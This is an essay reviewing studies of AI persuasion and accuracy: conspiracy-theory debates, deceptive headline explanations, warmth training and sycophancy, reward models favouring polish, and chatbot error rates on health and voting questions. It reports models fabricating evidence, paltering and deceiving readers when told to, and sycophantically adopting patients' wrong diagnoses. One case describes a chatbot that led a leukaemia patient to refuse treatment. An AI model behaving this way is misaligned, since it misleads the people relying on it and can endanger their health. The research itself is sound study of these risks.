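True claims had no advantage when measured by the change in correct answers. The gain from truthful persuasion minus the loss from false persuasion was −2.9 percentage points for Claude, zero for the human persuaders and −9.2 points for DeepSeek. Claude's figure is too small to mean much, because it is smaller than a discrepancy in the reported results. With two possible answers, following truthful advice is the same as answering correctly, but Liu and colleagues report rates of 88.6% for following truthful advice and 82.4% for answering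 correctly, a gap of 6.2 points.

This way of counting is also biased against truthful persuasion because scores had more room to fall than to rise, as Liu and colleagues point out. Without help, about 30 of every 100 answers would have been wrong, and Claude corrected a net 12 of them, or 41%. About 70 would have been right, and Claude made a net 15 of them wrong, or 22%. The difference between these two rates, the truth advantage, is 19 percentage points for Claude, 15 for the humans and 10 for DeepSeek.

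This does not show that the arguments for the right answers were better. People who would have answered correctly often knew the answer, while many who would have been wrong were presumably guessing, and a guess is easier to change. A fairer test would use questions on which people working alone score about 50%.

Claude persuaded people more often than the paid humans did, and its lead was larger when it argued for wrong answers (10.3 points) than for right ones (3.5 points). In an exploratory analysis, part of its overall lead was associated with words of complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "definitely", which a model can use as easily for a false answer as for a true one.

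### Explaining why a headline is true or false

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested written explanations instead of conversations. In the news part of the experiment, 589 participants rated headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), received feedback from an AI system and could then revise their ratings. The feedback was honest for some headlines and deceptive for others. One group saw only a "true" or "false" label, and another also saw an explanation by GPT-3.

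Deceptive explanations moved ratings further than honest ones. For true headlines, the average change was 0.94 points with a deceptive explanation and 0.54 with an honest one. For false headlines, it was 0.68 and 0.39. The truth advantage was therefore −0.40 points for true headlines and −0.29 for false ones, or about −10 and −7 on a 0-to-100 scale. After honest explanations, participants rated true headlines 3.8 on average and false ones 1.6. After deceptive explanations, they rated false headlines slightly more believable than true ones, at 2.6 against 2.4.

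These results also depend on how far ratings could move in each direction. The averages imply that participants initially rated false headlines at about 2.0, which is one point from the bottom of the scale and three from the top. Honest explanations moved those ratings roughly 40% of the way to the bottom, while deceptive ones moved them 23% of the way to the top, so honest explanations did better by this measure. True headlines started at about 3.3, and there honest explanations moved ratings 31% of the way to the top and deceptive ones moved them 41% of the way to the bottom. These are rough estimates from group averages, but they suggest that deception is better at making people doubt something true than at making them accept something false. This is worrying for health advice because someone who merely starts to doubt a vaccine may put off having it.

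### Arguing for and against the same conspiracy theory

The 2026 study by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues largely avoids the problem of unequal room for beliefs to move, because its participants started near the middle of the scale. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers kept only those who rated their belief between 25 and 75 out of 100. A model then argued for or against the theory. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so arguing against a theory nearly always meant arguing for the true side. The researchers allowed the model to invent evidence in every experiment except the third.

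The table shows how far belief moved on the 0-to-100 scale in the direction the model argued for. The truth advantage is the effect of arguing against the theory minus the effect of arguing for it.

| Model | Effect of arguing against | Effect of arguing for | Truth advantage | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 12.1 | 13.6 | −1.5 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 12.9 | 11.9 | 1.0 | 22.8% |
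| GPT-4o, told to be truthful | 11.0 | 4.6 | 6.4 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.1 | 23.2 | −6.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 18.5 | 20.9 | −2.4 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.3 | 16.1 | 9.2 | 88.6% |

When GPT-4o had permission to invent evidence, the truth advantage was statistically indistinguishable from zero. For Claude, Grok and Gemini, it averaged 0.2 points. The truth was easier for the models to support. When standard GPT-4o argued against a conspiracy theory, 4.5% of its claims were false, compared with 22.8% when it argued for one. But its readers were not noticeably less willing to believe the less accurate case. In the first two experiments, they rated the arguments for the conspiracy theory as stronger and more informative, but when all four experiments were analyzed together, the arguments against it had higher ratings.

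True claims did produce more large changes of mind. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Arguments for a theory tended to make many people a little more suspicious, while arguments against it led a smaller number to abandon it more completely.

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguing for a theory then raised belief by only 4.6 points, while arguing against it worked about as well as before. Part of the drop came from the 14.8% of conversations in which the model was told to promote a theory but made no real attempt to, often arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the researchers compared only conversations in which the model would have argued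 for either side, the truth advantage shrank to 3.1 points and was barely significant.

The researchers recruited participants for the third experiment separately instead of randomly assigning people to a truthful or an unrestricted model. These participants were about eleven years younger on average than those in the first two experiments. But age was not reliably related to how much people's views changed, so it is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

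GPT-5.2 behaved similarly without any instruction to be truthful. It tried to promote the theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was assigned to do so, and argued against the theory in most of the rest. Belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points on average, although the condition was designed to raise it. With both GPT-5.2 and the truthful version of GPT-4o, true claims had much of their advantage because the model did not argue wholeheartedly for false ones, rather than because readers saw through the arguments.

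Accurate claims can also promote a false theory. When GPT-4o argued for a theory, belief still rose in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. The model relied on using facts selectively, which researchers call paltering, so inventing them was less necessary. This may help explain why telling a model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive in the UK study.

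### When the truth has an advantage

Readers who already know something about the subject are harder to mislead, and they can also learn to distrust the model. In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, some people remained at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. After that, people followed Claude's advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Over the ten questions, they became less likely to accept Claude's wrong answers, by about 1.6 percentage points per question, but not significantly less likely to accept its right ones. The advantage of true claims over false ones therefore seems to have grown during the quiz. This analysis was exploratory, and the effect depends on catching the model in an error, which someone who asks one question about an unfamiliar symptom has little chance of doing.

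In the experiment by Danry and colleagues, participants who rated their own knowledge of a topic more highly were more inclined to believe false headlines after reading a deceptive explanation. They may have overestimated what they knew, or a plausible explanation may have made them feel well informed. Trust in AI does not help people tell true claims from false ones either. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade both for and against conspiracy theories.

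Falsehoods are less convincing when readers can check them without outside information. Danry and colleagues included some explanations that would not have supported the label even if they had been true. For false headlines, deceptive explanations with this flaw were 0.35 points less convincing than logically valid ones, enough to cancel the 0.32 points that a deceptive explanation typically added to a bare label. A careful reader can notice a gap in an argument just by reading it, but needs outside information to spot an invented statistic. Liu and colleagues prohibited web searches, and a typical conversation with GPT-4o in the conspiracy experiments lasted less than six minutes. Readers with more time and a search engine might catch more false claims.

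The false beliefs did not last when someone else checked the claims. After the conversations that promoted a conspiracy theory, Costello and colleagues told participants that the AI might have misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. People who get a wrong answer from an ordinary chatbot rarely receive such an immediate and specific correction.

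The truth advantage was clearest in what people were willing to say publicly. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about the theory before and after the conversation. When the models argued against a theory, the share of participants who would post against it rose by 22.2 percentage points on average. When Claude and Grok argued for a theory, the share who would post in favour of it rose by only 8.8 and 8.5 points, and neither increase was statistically significant. The truth advantage was therefore roughly 13 points, even though both models had changed private beliefs at least as much when arguing for a theory as when arguing against one.

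The posts were hypothetical, but Costello and colleagues cite earlier research in which what people said they would share was a reasonable guide to what they actually shared. They suggest that people take more care in public because sharing something false can damage their reputation. A person who privately asks a chatbot whether to have a vaccine lacks that incentive because there is no audience.

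## The case that style convinces readers whether or not the answer is true

People who ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar symptom often know too little to check the answer. According to the third view of persuasion and accuracy, they judge it by how long, well organised, confident and friendly it is, and by whether it agrees with them. A model can give a wrong answer these qualities as easily as a right one. If readers judged answers only by these qualities, they would accept right and wrong ones at the same rate.

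A full test would present true and false answers in several styles and measure what readers then believed. Hardly any experiments do all of this. Most use only true or only false answers, or record ratings instead of beliefs, so the evidence for this view comes from several partial tests.

### Length and stated confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues came closest to a full test in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). They showed 301 US participants exam and trivia questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The models were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now old.

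The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its own answer, which chatbots do not normally display. They measured how well each separated right answers from wrong ones with a statistic called AUC:

AUC = probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one

Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfectly separating correct from incorrect answers gives 1. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while participants' estimates scored 0.59 to 0.60. The models' probabilities were a fair guide to which answers were doubtful, but the explanations conveyed very little of that information. On the exam questions, participants also thought the answers were more accurate than they were.

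In a second experiment, the researchers varied the explanations' length and stated confidence. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The briefest versions gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure", about nine words in total. Participants had more confidence in longer explanations, but the extra words did not help them spot mistakes. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the briefest versions, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

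Stated confidence also had a strong effect. Participants trusted "I am sure" more than "I am somewhat sure", and trusted "I am not sure" least. Unlike length, these phrases can be informative. When Steyvers and colleagues selected the responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, participants' estimates better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Participants' own answers to the exam questions did not improve, probably because they knew little about the subjects. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right in 33% of cases, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

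### A conversational tone

In an experiment reported in *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 adults that they were testing a new AI health assistant, which in fact gave them false information. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy, according to McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*.

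Half of the design concerned tone. According to the Russian online newspaper Век, in *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), the more conversational version greeted people, made small talk, remembered details from earlier in the chat and displayed its replies letter by letter, as if typing. Participants trusted this version more, though they did not think it more accurate or objective than the plainer one. The tone weakened their usual impression of machines as mechanical and incapable of human judgement, and Liao and Sundar attribute the extra trust to that change.

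Participants who used a button to verify the information found it less credible, but a warning that it might be wrong made little difference on its own. Of the 122 people who could choose whether to use the button, 61 did.

Because the assistant gave only false information, the experiment cannot show whether a friendly tone helps false answers more than true ones. It evidently helps some true ones, since *Designing chatbots for misinformation correction* (Ho, Wijaya and Ou, 2025) found that human-like cues increased trust in a chatbot that corrected scientific misinformation and made people more willing to share its corrections. A public health agency could therefore use the same tone to increase trust in accurate information. Both experiments measured trust and credibility rather than changes in belief.

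### Clarity and completeness

*Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM and Human Experts* (Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues, 2025) compared professional fact-checkers' articles on COVID-19 claims with articles by GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral. Ninety-nine US adults each read five pairs of articles and chose which article in each pair was clearer, which was more complete and which was more persuasive. They did not know that a model had written one article in each pair.

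Readers preferred the model's article for clarity in 308 of the 495 comparisons (62.2%), for completeness in 307 (62.0%) and for persuasiveness in 306 (61.8%). These nearly identical results suggest that many readers formed one overall impression and applied it to all three questions. For persuasiveness, readers preferred the human article in 29.1% of comparisons and had no preference in the rest. When asked for their reasons, they mentioned focus, a neutral tone, accessible language and a professional appearance.

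From an automated analysis of the texts, one would have expected the opposite result. On average, the models' articles used less evidence, expressed less certainty and were harder to read by standard formulas. Zhou and colleagues suggest that apparent clarity and professionalism may hide weaker reasoning. But the analysis covered all of the roughly 1,500 human articles, which averaged 765 words, compared with 335 for the models' articles. The readers saw only human articles of 250 to 350 words, so the two sets of results are based on somewhat different texts.

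The models' lower certainty did not put readers off, which seems to conflict with the experiments on stated confidence. The results may differ because "I am not sure that the answer is B" gives readers a reason to doubt the answer itself, while a measured tone can make a firm conclusion sound fair. Readers also found the models' articles more persuasive when those articles referred to authority less than the human articles beside them did.

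The models usually agreed with the fact-checkers that a claim was false, so the comparison was mostly between two correct explanations. A clear and neutral defence of the false claim might have done just as well, or readers might have noticed something wrong with it.

### Sounding factual about policy

In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) measured changes in readers' opinions as well as their impressions. In late 2022, 4,829 Americans read either a persuasive message about a policy or a neutral text on an unrelated topic such as the history of skiing. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 wrote some of the persuasive messages, and members of the public wrote others, with a $100 prize for the most persuasive.

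The models' messages raised support for a public smoking ban by 3.62 points on a 0-to-100 scale, and the human messages raised it by 3.36. For a ban on assault weapons, the models' messages raised support by 1.81 points and the human messages by 2.35. Neither difference was statistically significant. In a third experiment, which covered a carbon tax, paid parental leave and two other policies, the models' messages raised support by 3.15 points.

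About 94% of people who read a model's message thought a human had written it, so a belief that machines are objective cannot explain their ratings. They rated its author as better informed than the human writers (by 3.6 points), more logical (by 3.5) and less angry (by 7.3). A statistical analysis linked part of the models' persuasive effect to the impression that the author used facts and logic. The human writers seemed more original and told more vivid stories, and the analysis linked their success to these impressions. Bai and colleagues warn that this kind of analysis is poor at identifying causes.

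The results give only limited support to the view that style persuades readers whether or not the answer is true. The models' messages sounded better informed than the human ones but were no more persuasive overall. They were also longer, at 237 words against 200, and may have contained more facts. If so, readers who found them better informed were judging the content correctly. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not test whether false messages would also have been persuasive.

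### Warmth and mistaken beliefs

A writer can add the styles discussed so far to an answer without changing what it says, but this is harder with warmth. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, rewrote replies from real chatbot conversations to be more empathetic and informal while keeping the same content. They then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o and two Llama models, on the rewritten replies.

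The warmer models made more mistakes. Their error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical exam questions and by 8.4 on questions about common misconceptions. The average increase across four sets of questions was 7.4 points, although the paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the question came with a remark that the user was feeling sad, and was 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief.

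A summary under the same title gives a medical example. Most models confirm that coughing to stop a heart attack is a hoax, but a warmer model may treat the idea as interesting.

Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. Three of the models did about as well as before or better when trained on cold, direct versions of the same replies, so fine-tuning alone was not the cause. The warm models mostly kept their scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. Their replies were shorter, and shorter replies contained slightly more errors, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. The researchers suspect that warmth and a reluctance to contradict people go together in the human writing that models learn from.

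If a friendly tone both wins trust and brings more errors, the problem is worse than the style view suggests, because the answers readers trust most would also contain more errors. But no experiment has shown both effects with the same chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues tested models, not readers, and Liao and Sundar wrote their assistant's false claims themselves. A developer could also train a model for both warmth and accuracy, which the warmth experiments did not try.

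Sycophancy is researchers' term for a model's tendency to go along with what the user believes. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of Joe Riley, an elderly man with leukaemia. In 2025 a chatbot convinced him that he had a rare complication and that his oncologist's treatment would make it worse. He refused treatment even after two doctors who had written a study the chatbot cited told his son that the chatbot was wrong. By the time he agreed to treatment, it was too late to save him.

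The researchers tested how often models adopt a patient's mistaken belief by giving nine of them 1,391 medical cases and asking for a ranked list of diagnoses. A simulated patient then insisted on a wrong diagnosis over three further turns, adding no new symptoms. On average, the models made the patient's belief their leading diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations. The rate was 32.1% when the belief was close to the correct diagnosis. When the patient claimed to have a rare disease that doctors had long dismissed, the rate across all wrong beliefs was 43.0%.

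The newest commercial models did better, though Claude Sonnet 5 still adopted 10.7% of the plausible wrong diagnoses and GPT-5.6 Luna 15.7%. Claude never accepted a disease that the researchers had invented, GPT-5.6 Luna accepted one 2.8% of the time, and Google's open Gemma model accepted half of them. Some cases are hard enough that the model's original diagnosis was probably wrong too, so not every change replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

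*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by challenging models only after they had answered correctly. Across five open models and 500 medical questions, the models gave up the correct answer in 7.0% of challenges. When the user's opening question contained the false claim, they endorsed it only 2.5% of the time. They gave in more often to users who claimed to be doctors. Invented evidence made them more likely to accept a false claim in an opening question but less likely to accept it in a later challenge, apparently because they examined the evidence more closely in that case.

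These rates are much lower than those Manoranjan and colleagues found, probably because the questions had well-documented answers and the user objected once instead of three times. Both studies used scripted or simulated users, so they measure how often models agree with mistaken people, not how persuasive that agreement is. Someone who already holds a mistaken belief may have little room to move further towards it. The harm may be that they miss a correction or become confident enough in the belief to act on it.

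### How training on approval rewards style

Models may acquire some of these habits in post-training. A common method begins with people comparing two replies to the same question and choosing the better one. Developers train a reward model on thousands of these choices, then adjust the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. A standard formula relates the scores of two replies, A and B, to the raters' choices:

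probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The reward model learns whatever features predict raters' choices. If raters can't tell which of two medical answers is correct, but like detail and a sympathetic tone, the scores will reflect detail and sympathy more than correctness. Suppose a correct answer gains one point and a polished one gains two. A polished wrong answer then scores one point more than a plain right answer, and raters prefer it 73% of the time. Correctness still counts, because raters also prefer the right answer 73% of the time when both are equally polished. But polish is worth more, and training will favour it wherever it is easier to improve than accuracy.

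Manoranjan and colleagues cite earlier research in which reward models of this kind favoured sycophantic replies. Other researchers found in 2024 that training on human approval can make a model's wrong answers more convincing to the people who rate them. Raters with expert knowledge, or enough time to check the answers, would weaken this effect because their choices would depend more on accuracy.

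### Persuasion that nobody asked for

Most persuasion experiments tell the model to persuade, which people with everyday questions rarely do. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) examined what models do without that instruction. They turned 40 Reddit posts into questions about mental health, politics, marketing and topics that people wanted explained simply. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, then discussed the questions with simulated users.

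All but three of 7,657 AI replies used at least one of 40 persuasive techniques. Appeals to logic appeared in 68.9% of the replies, and framing, which presents the facts from a particular angle, in 34.3%. Among popular human comments on the same posts, 63.4% used a technique and only 22.6% appealed to logic. People relied more on negative emotions and personal experience than the models did. On mental health, the models offered encouragement in 53.1% of replies, compared with 19.6% overall.

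The near-universal figure depends on a very broad definition of persuasion. A chatbot that explains why antibiotics do not work against viruses counts as appealing to logic, and few people would want it to stop. Poungpeth and colleagues note that a reply can contain a persuasion technique without being persuasive, and they did not measure what anyone believed afterwards. The comparison with human comments is more informative because it suggests that ordinary chatbot answers already have the reasoned, factual style that readers of Bai and colleagues' messages associated with a well-informed author.

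The models became more one-sided when told to persuade. Appeals to logic rose to 77.4%, framing became 18.4 percentage points more common, and prompts for the user to reflect fell to 3.7%. Experiments that use such an instruction may therefore overstate how hard chatbots push users in ordinary conversations.

### Whether information can be a matter of style

The largest political experiments seem to contradict the style view. In the UK study by Hackenburg and colleagues, prompting models to use facts was more persuasive than prompting them to use stories or appeal to the reader's values. Lin and colleagues also found that models persuaded voters with relevant facts and evidence, not with sophisticated psychological techniques. Adapting the delivery to the audience also seems to add little. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that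 neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

But readers can respond to information without knowing whether it is true. Two answers could be identical except that one puts the rate of a vaccine's side effect at 3 in a million and the other at 300 in a million. Both would be equally fluent, precise and confident. If style means everything that stays the same when a false claim replaces a true one, then precision and the number of claims are part of style. Information density includes false claims as well as true ones, so its link with persuasion in the UK study is compatible with the style view.

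This definition risks making the view true by default, since almost any sign of knowledge other than the facts themselves would count as style. Readers also have some reason to rely on such signs. Giving a detailed and coherent account of a disease used to require some knowledge of it, or at least some effort, so detail was reasonable evidence of expertise. A language model can supply the detail without the knowledge, and readers may be slow to adjust. A citation can mislead in the same way if nobody opens it.

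If only appearance matters, false claims that look just like true ones should be equally persuasive. The UK results suggest that they are not, but those results only compare whole experimental conditions. In their conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues randomly assigned the side that the model argued for and found no consistent advantage for the truth when models could invent evidence.

Readers notice some faults in content, such as the illogical explanations in Danry and colleagues' headline experiment. The style view is therefore most plausible for statements that readers cannot judge without outside knowledge, such as the side-effect rate of a vaccine, the survival rate for a cancer or the cost of a policy. Researchers could test it directly by changing only the figures in otherwise identical answers, then asking readers what they believe.

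## How often health and policy answers are wrong, and whether their sources show it

The more often a chatbot is wrong, the greater the risk to readers who can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Published error rates for chatbot answers on health and civic questions range from about 2% to 50%. Some chatbots are more accurate than others, but much of the variation comes from how researchers worded their questions, what they counted as an error and how old the models were.

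BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* (April 2026) reports the highest figure, from an audit in the journal BMJ Open. In February 2025, the researchers asked each of five chatbots 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They rated 49.6% of the 250 answers problematic, meaning that someone who followed the answer without professional guidance could plausibly choose an ineffective treatment or come to harm. About 20% of all answers were highly problematic. The researchers also checked for false balance, which means giving unscientific claims the same standing as scientific ones.

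The researchers wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, and they accept that this may have overstated the problem. Open-ended questions, which typically asked for a list, produced highly problematic answers 32% of the time, compared with 7% for closed questions, which often had a single correct answer. A list gives a chatbot more chances to go wrong, and a request for one often presupposes that there is something to list. Someone who asks which supplements cure arthritis, for example, assumes that some do, and the chatbot needs to dispute that assumption instead of naming supplements.

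The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition. They refused only two questions and included few caveats in their other answers, so a reader could not have picked out the bad answers by their tone.

### Vaccine questions with a fixed answer

Chatbots look far more accurate on multiple-choice tests. In *Assessment of vaccine information accuracy across large language models*, Siebielec and Raciborski (2026) put 90 questions from a Polish public health website to the free versions of four chatbots in March 2026. Gemini answered 98% correctly, DeepSeek 97%, Copilot 92% and ChatGPT 86%. The chatbots only had to recognise the right answer among four options, which a parent typing in a question would not provide.

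All four chatbots wrongly answered the same question about the chickenpox vaccine, perhaps because they share a knowledge gap or because the question was debatable. More troubling, ChatGPT and Copilot both wrongly answered a question on whether the mRNA in COVID-19 vaccines causes long-term side effects. Siebielec and Raciborski also asked two open questions, including one about the advantages and disadvantages of universal vaccine mandates. They judged the answers correct but too vague to be useful on their own. However, they had asked for no more than 200 words in everyday language, which left little room for the statistics they wanted.

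A much larger test gave slightly lower scores. In *Evaluating large language models on multilingual vaccine knowledge*, Chen, Wass and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models 1,886 multiple-choice questions about 14 vaccines. Average accuracy was 86.0% in English, 83.7% in Spanish and 80.0% in Chinese. The Spanish average is misleadingly low because accuracy dropped to 70.6% when the researchers told the models to reason step by step. When they simply asked the question, the models did better in Spanish (90.3%) than in English (85.0%). The questions also differed between languages. On 100 questions matched across the three languages, the two models tested did about equally well in each.

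The models did best on myths and misconceptions, with 93.0% correct, and among the worst on dosing and recommendations, which people need to plan a vaccination, with 82.5%. Many published sources rebut myths, while the right dose depends on a person's age, health and country. In a sample of 150 wrong answers, about half were general statements that ignored the rules for the particular vaccine. Another third contained errors about the interval between doses, the age group or reasons not to vaccinate. One model recommended two doses for people aged 15 or over who needed three, and another did not rule out a live vaccine during pregnancy.

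Newer models were slightly more accurate on average. The six that Chen, Wass and colleagues classed as flagships averaged about 87%, compared with 83% for the seven earlier ones. GPT-4o, from the earlier group, had the highest score, 90.3%, and did better than the newer GPT-4.5. Accuracy rose after GPT-3.5, which scored 77.9%, but all 13 models are now old, so these results can't show how accurate the chatbots of late 2026 are.

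### What researchers count as an error

A multiple-choice answer contains one claim, but an ordinary chatbot answer may contain twenty. If researchers count an answer as wrong whenever any part of it is wrong, longer answers will have higher error rates even if the model is equally reliable on each claim:

share of answers with an error = 1 − (1 − error rate per claim)^(number of claims)

If 2% of a model's claims are false and the errors fall at random, about 10% of its five-claim answers and 33% of its twenty-claim answers will contain at least one error. A model could therefore score 98% on a multiple-choice test and still make a mistake in about a third of its long answers.

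The definition can change the result of a single study just as much. Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. According to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. An answer could count towards the 90% without containing a false statement. As in the BMJ Open audit, an answer's tone did not indicate its quality. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) describes biased or inaccurate answers that were more misleading because they sounded confident.

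Medical studies often distinguish between flawed answers and dangerous ones. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* cites a test by Draelos and colleagues in which four chatbots answered patients' requests for advice. Between 21.6% and 43.2% of the answers were problematic, depending on the chatbot, and 5% to 13% were unsafe.

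Newer chatbots still make mistakes on less familiar subjects. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* (November 2026) covers 44 answers about an injury to the cartilage and ligaments of the wrist. Eight answers (18.2%) contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, though none contained potentially harmful advice. Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash each gave four of the eight, while ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity gave none. Each chatbot gave only 11 answers, so a perfect score is weak evidence of accuracy. A chatbot that made an error in one answer out of five would still have about a 9% chance of making none in 11.

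### What the answer leaves out

Counting false statements misses the most common kind of dangerous medical error. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on 100 real cases in which doctors had written to specialists for advice. The researchers added ten variants of each case, changing details that should not affect the recommendation. A panel of 29 physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug, for benefit and harm. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians who rated the action gave it the most serious rating.

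Advice from 20 language models and four tools made for clinicians carried a risk of severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The clinical tools, which look up medical literature before they answer, had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, in which the system failed to recommend something the patient needed. Readers can't notice an omission unless they already know what a complete answer would include.

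Wu and colleagues also found that if the doctor did nothing, there was a risk of severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for the advice of any system they tested. An imperfect answer may therefore be better than none for a patient who would otherwise wait months for a specialist. The researchers also gave 101 doctors six cases each, some with access to GPT-5.4 and some without. The doctors wrote better plans with the model's help, but they often left out useful recommendations it made.

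The rates from this test don't apply directly to the public. The questions came from doctors, who described the patient in clinical detail that most patients could not provide. On the other hand, the automated grader often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it, so the test may overstate the number of omissions.

People also ask questions that rest on a mistake. *MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,103 such questions from a Reddit forum where verified doctors reply. In each case, the doctor corrected the patient's assumption instead of answering the question as asked. In an example modelled on these posts, a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin asks how to remove a splinter from her red, injured toe. Diabetic feet can quickly become infected, so she needs to have the toe examined instead of digging around in it at home.

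The researchers put 100 of the questions to five models and checked whether each answer corrected a false assumption and whether it went on to give the advice the patient had wrongly asked for.

| Model | Corrected a false assumption | Gave the advice anyway |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 60% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 72% | 80% |
| MedGemma-27b | 71% | 74% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50% | 74% |

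GPT-5's two figures add up to 161%, so at least 61 of its 100 answers must have done both. In the splinter example, it warned the woman not to remove the splinter herself if the toe was red, then explained how to do it. Physicians read ten of the answers in which GPT-5 had made a correction and found that the correction took up 5% of the text or less in three of them. An answer like the splinter one could score well in a claim-by-claim check, because the warning is true and the instructions may accurately describe how to remove a splinter, but it would still give the woman a method for doing something dangerous.

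Even when Sambara and colleagues gave the models a list of the patient's false assumptions, GPT-5 still provided the unwanted advice in 60% of cases and Claude in 33%. Letting the models consult medical texts made them less likely to give the advice, but also less likely to correct the assumption. The researchers suspect that training models to be helpful has taught them to answer the question asked. Their standard is strict, since any instructions for removing the splinter count against an answer, even alongside advice to go to hospital. They also tested only questions that needed a correction, so a model that challenged every patient would have scored perfectly.

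### Rules for voting

Questions about how to vote are a convenient test of civic accuracy because they have official answers. In autumn 2026, the public affairs firm Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots for a nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good. According to *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of NPR's reporting, 13.9% of the October answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline or turning up on the wrong day.

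Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. In one case, Claude gave voter registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Anthropic objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit that ran the test replied that it had found comparable results on the ordinary website.

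An earlier test found a similar share of wrong answers. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a report from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six chatbots 15 questions about each of ten US states in June 2026. In English, 6% of the answers were inaccurate, 6% were outdated and 16% were incomplete. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time, compared with 61% for Muse Spark. The average share of accurate and complete answers across all six chatbots fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish, mostly because the Spanish answers left out conditions and exceptions.

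De la Fuente and colleagues say that the 12% of answers that were inaccurate or outdated could have affected someone's ability to vote. By their definitions, the incomplete answers could have too, because they called an answer incomplete only if the omission could lead to a rejected ballot, a missed deadline or a voter being turned away. Including those answers would raise the share of potentially harmful answers to 29%. The researchers chose the states partly because rules there had recently changed or were in dispute, so the national rate is probably lower.

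The six chatbots were much better at resisting false claims. De la Fuente and colleagues asked them leading questions about topics such as voting by noncitizens and tampering with voting machines. Most answers refuted the claim, and no model endorsed the claims more than 4% of the time. The vaccine tests produced the same contrast. Models handle well-known falsehoods well but make more mistakes with local rules and deadlines, which change often and get little written coverage.

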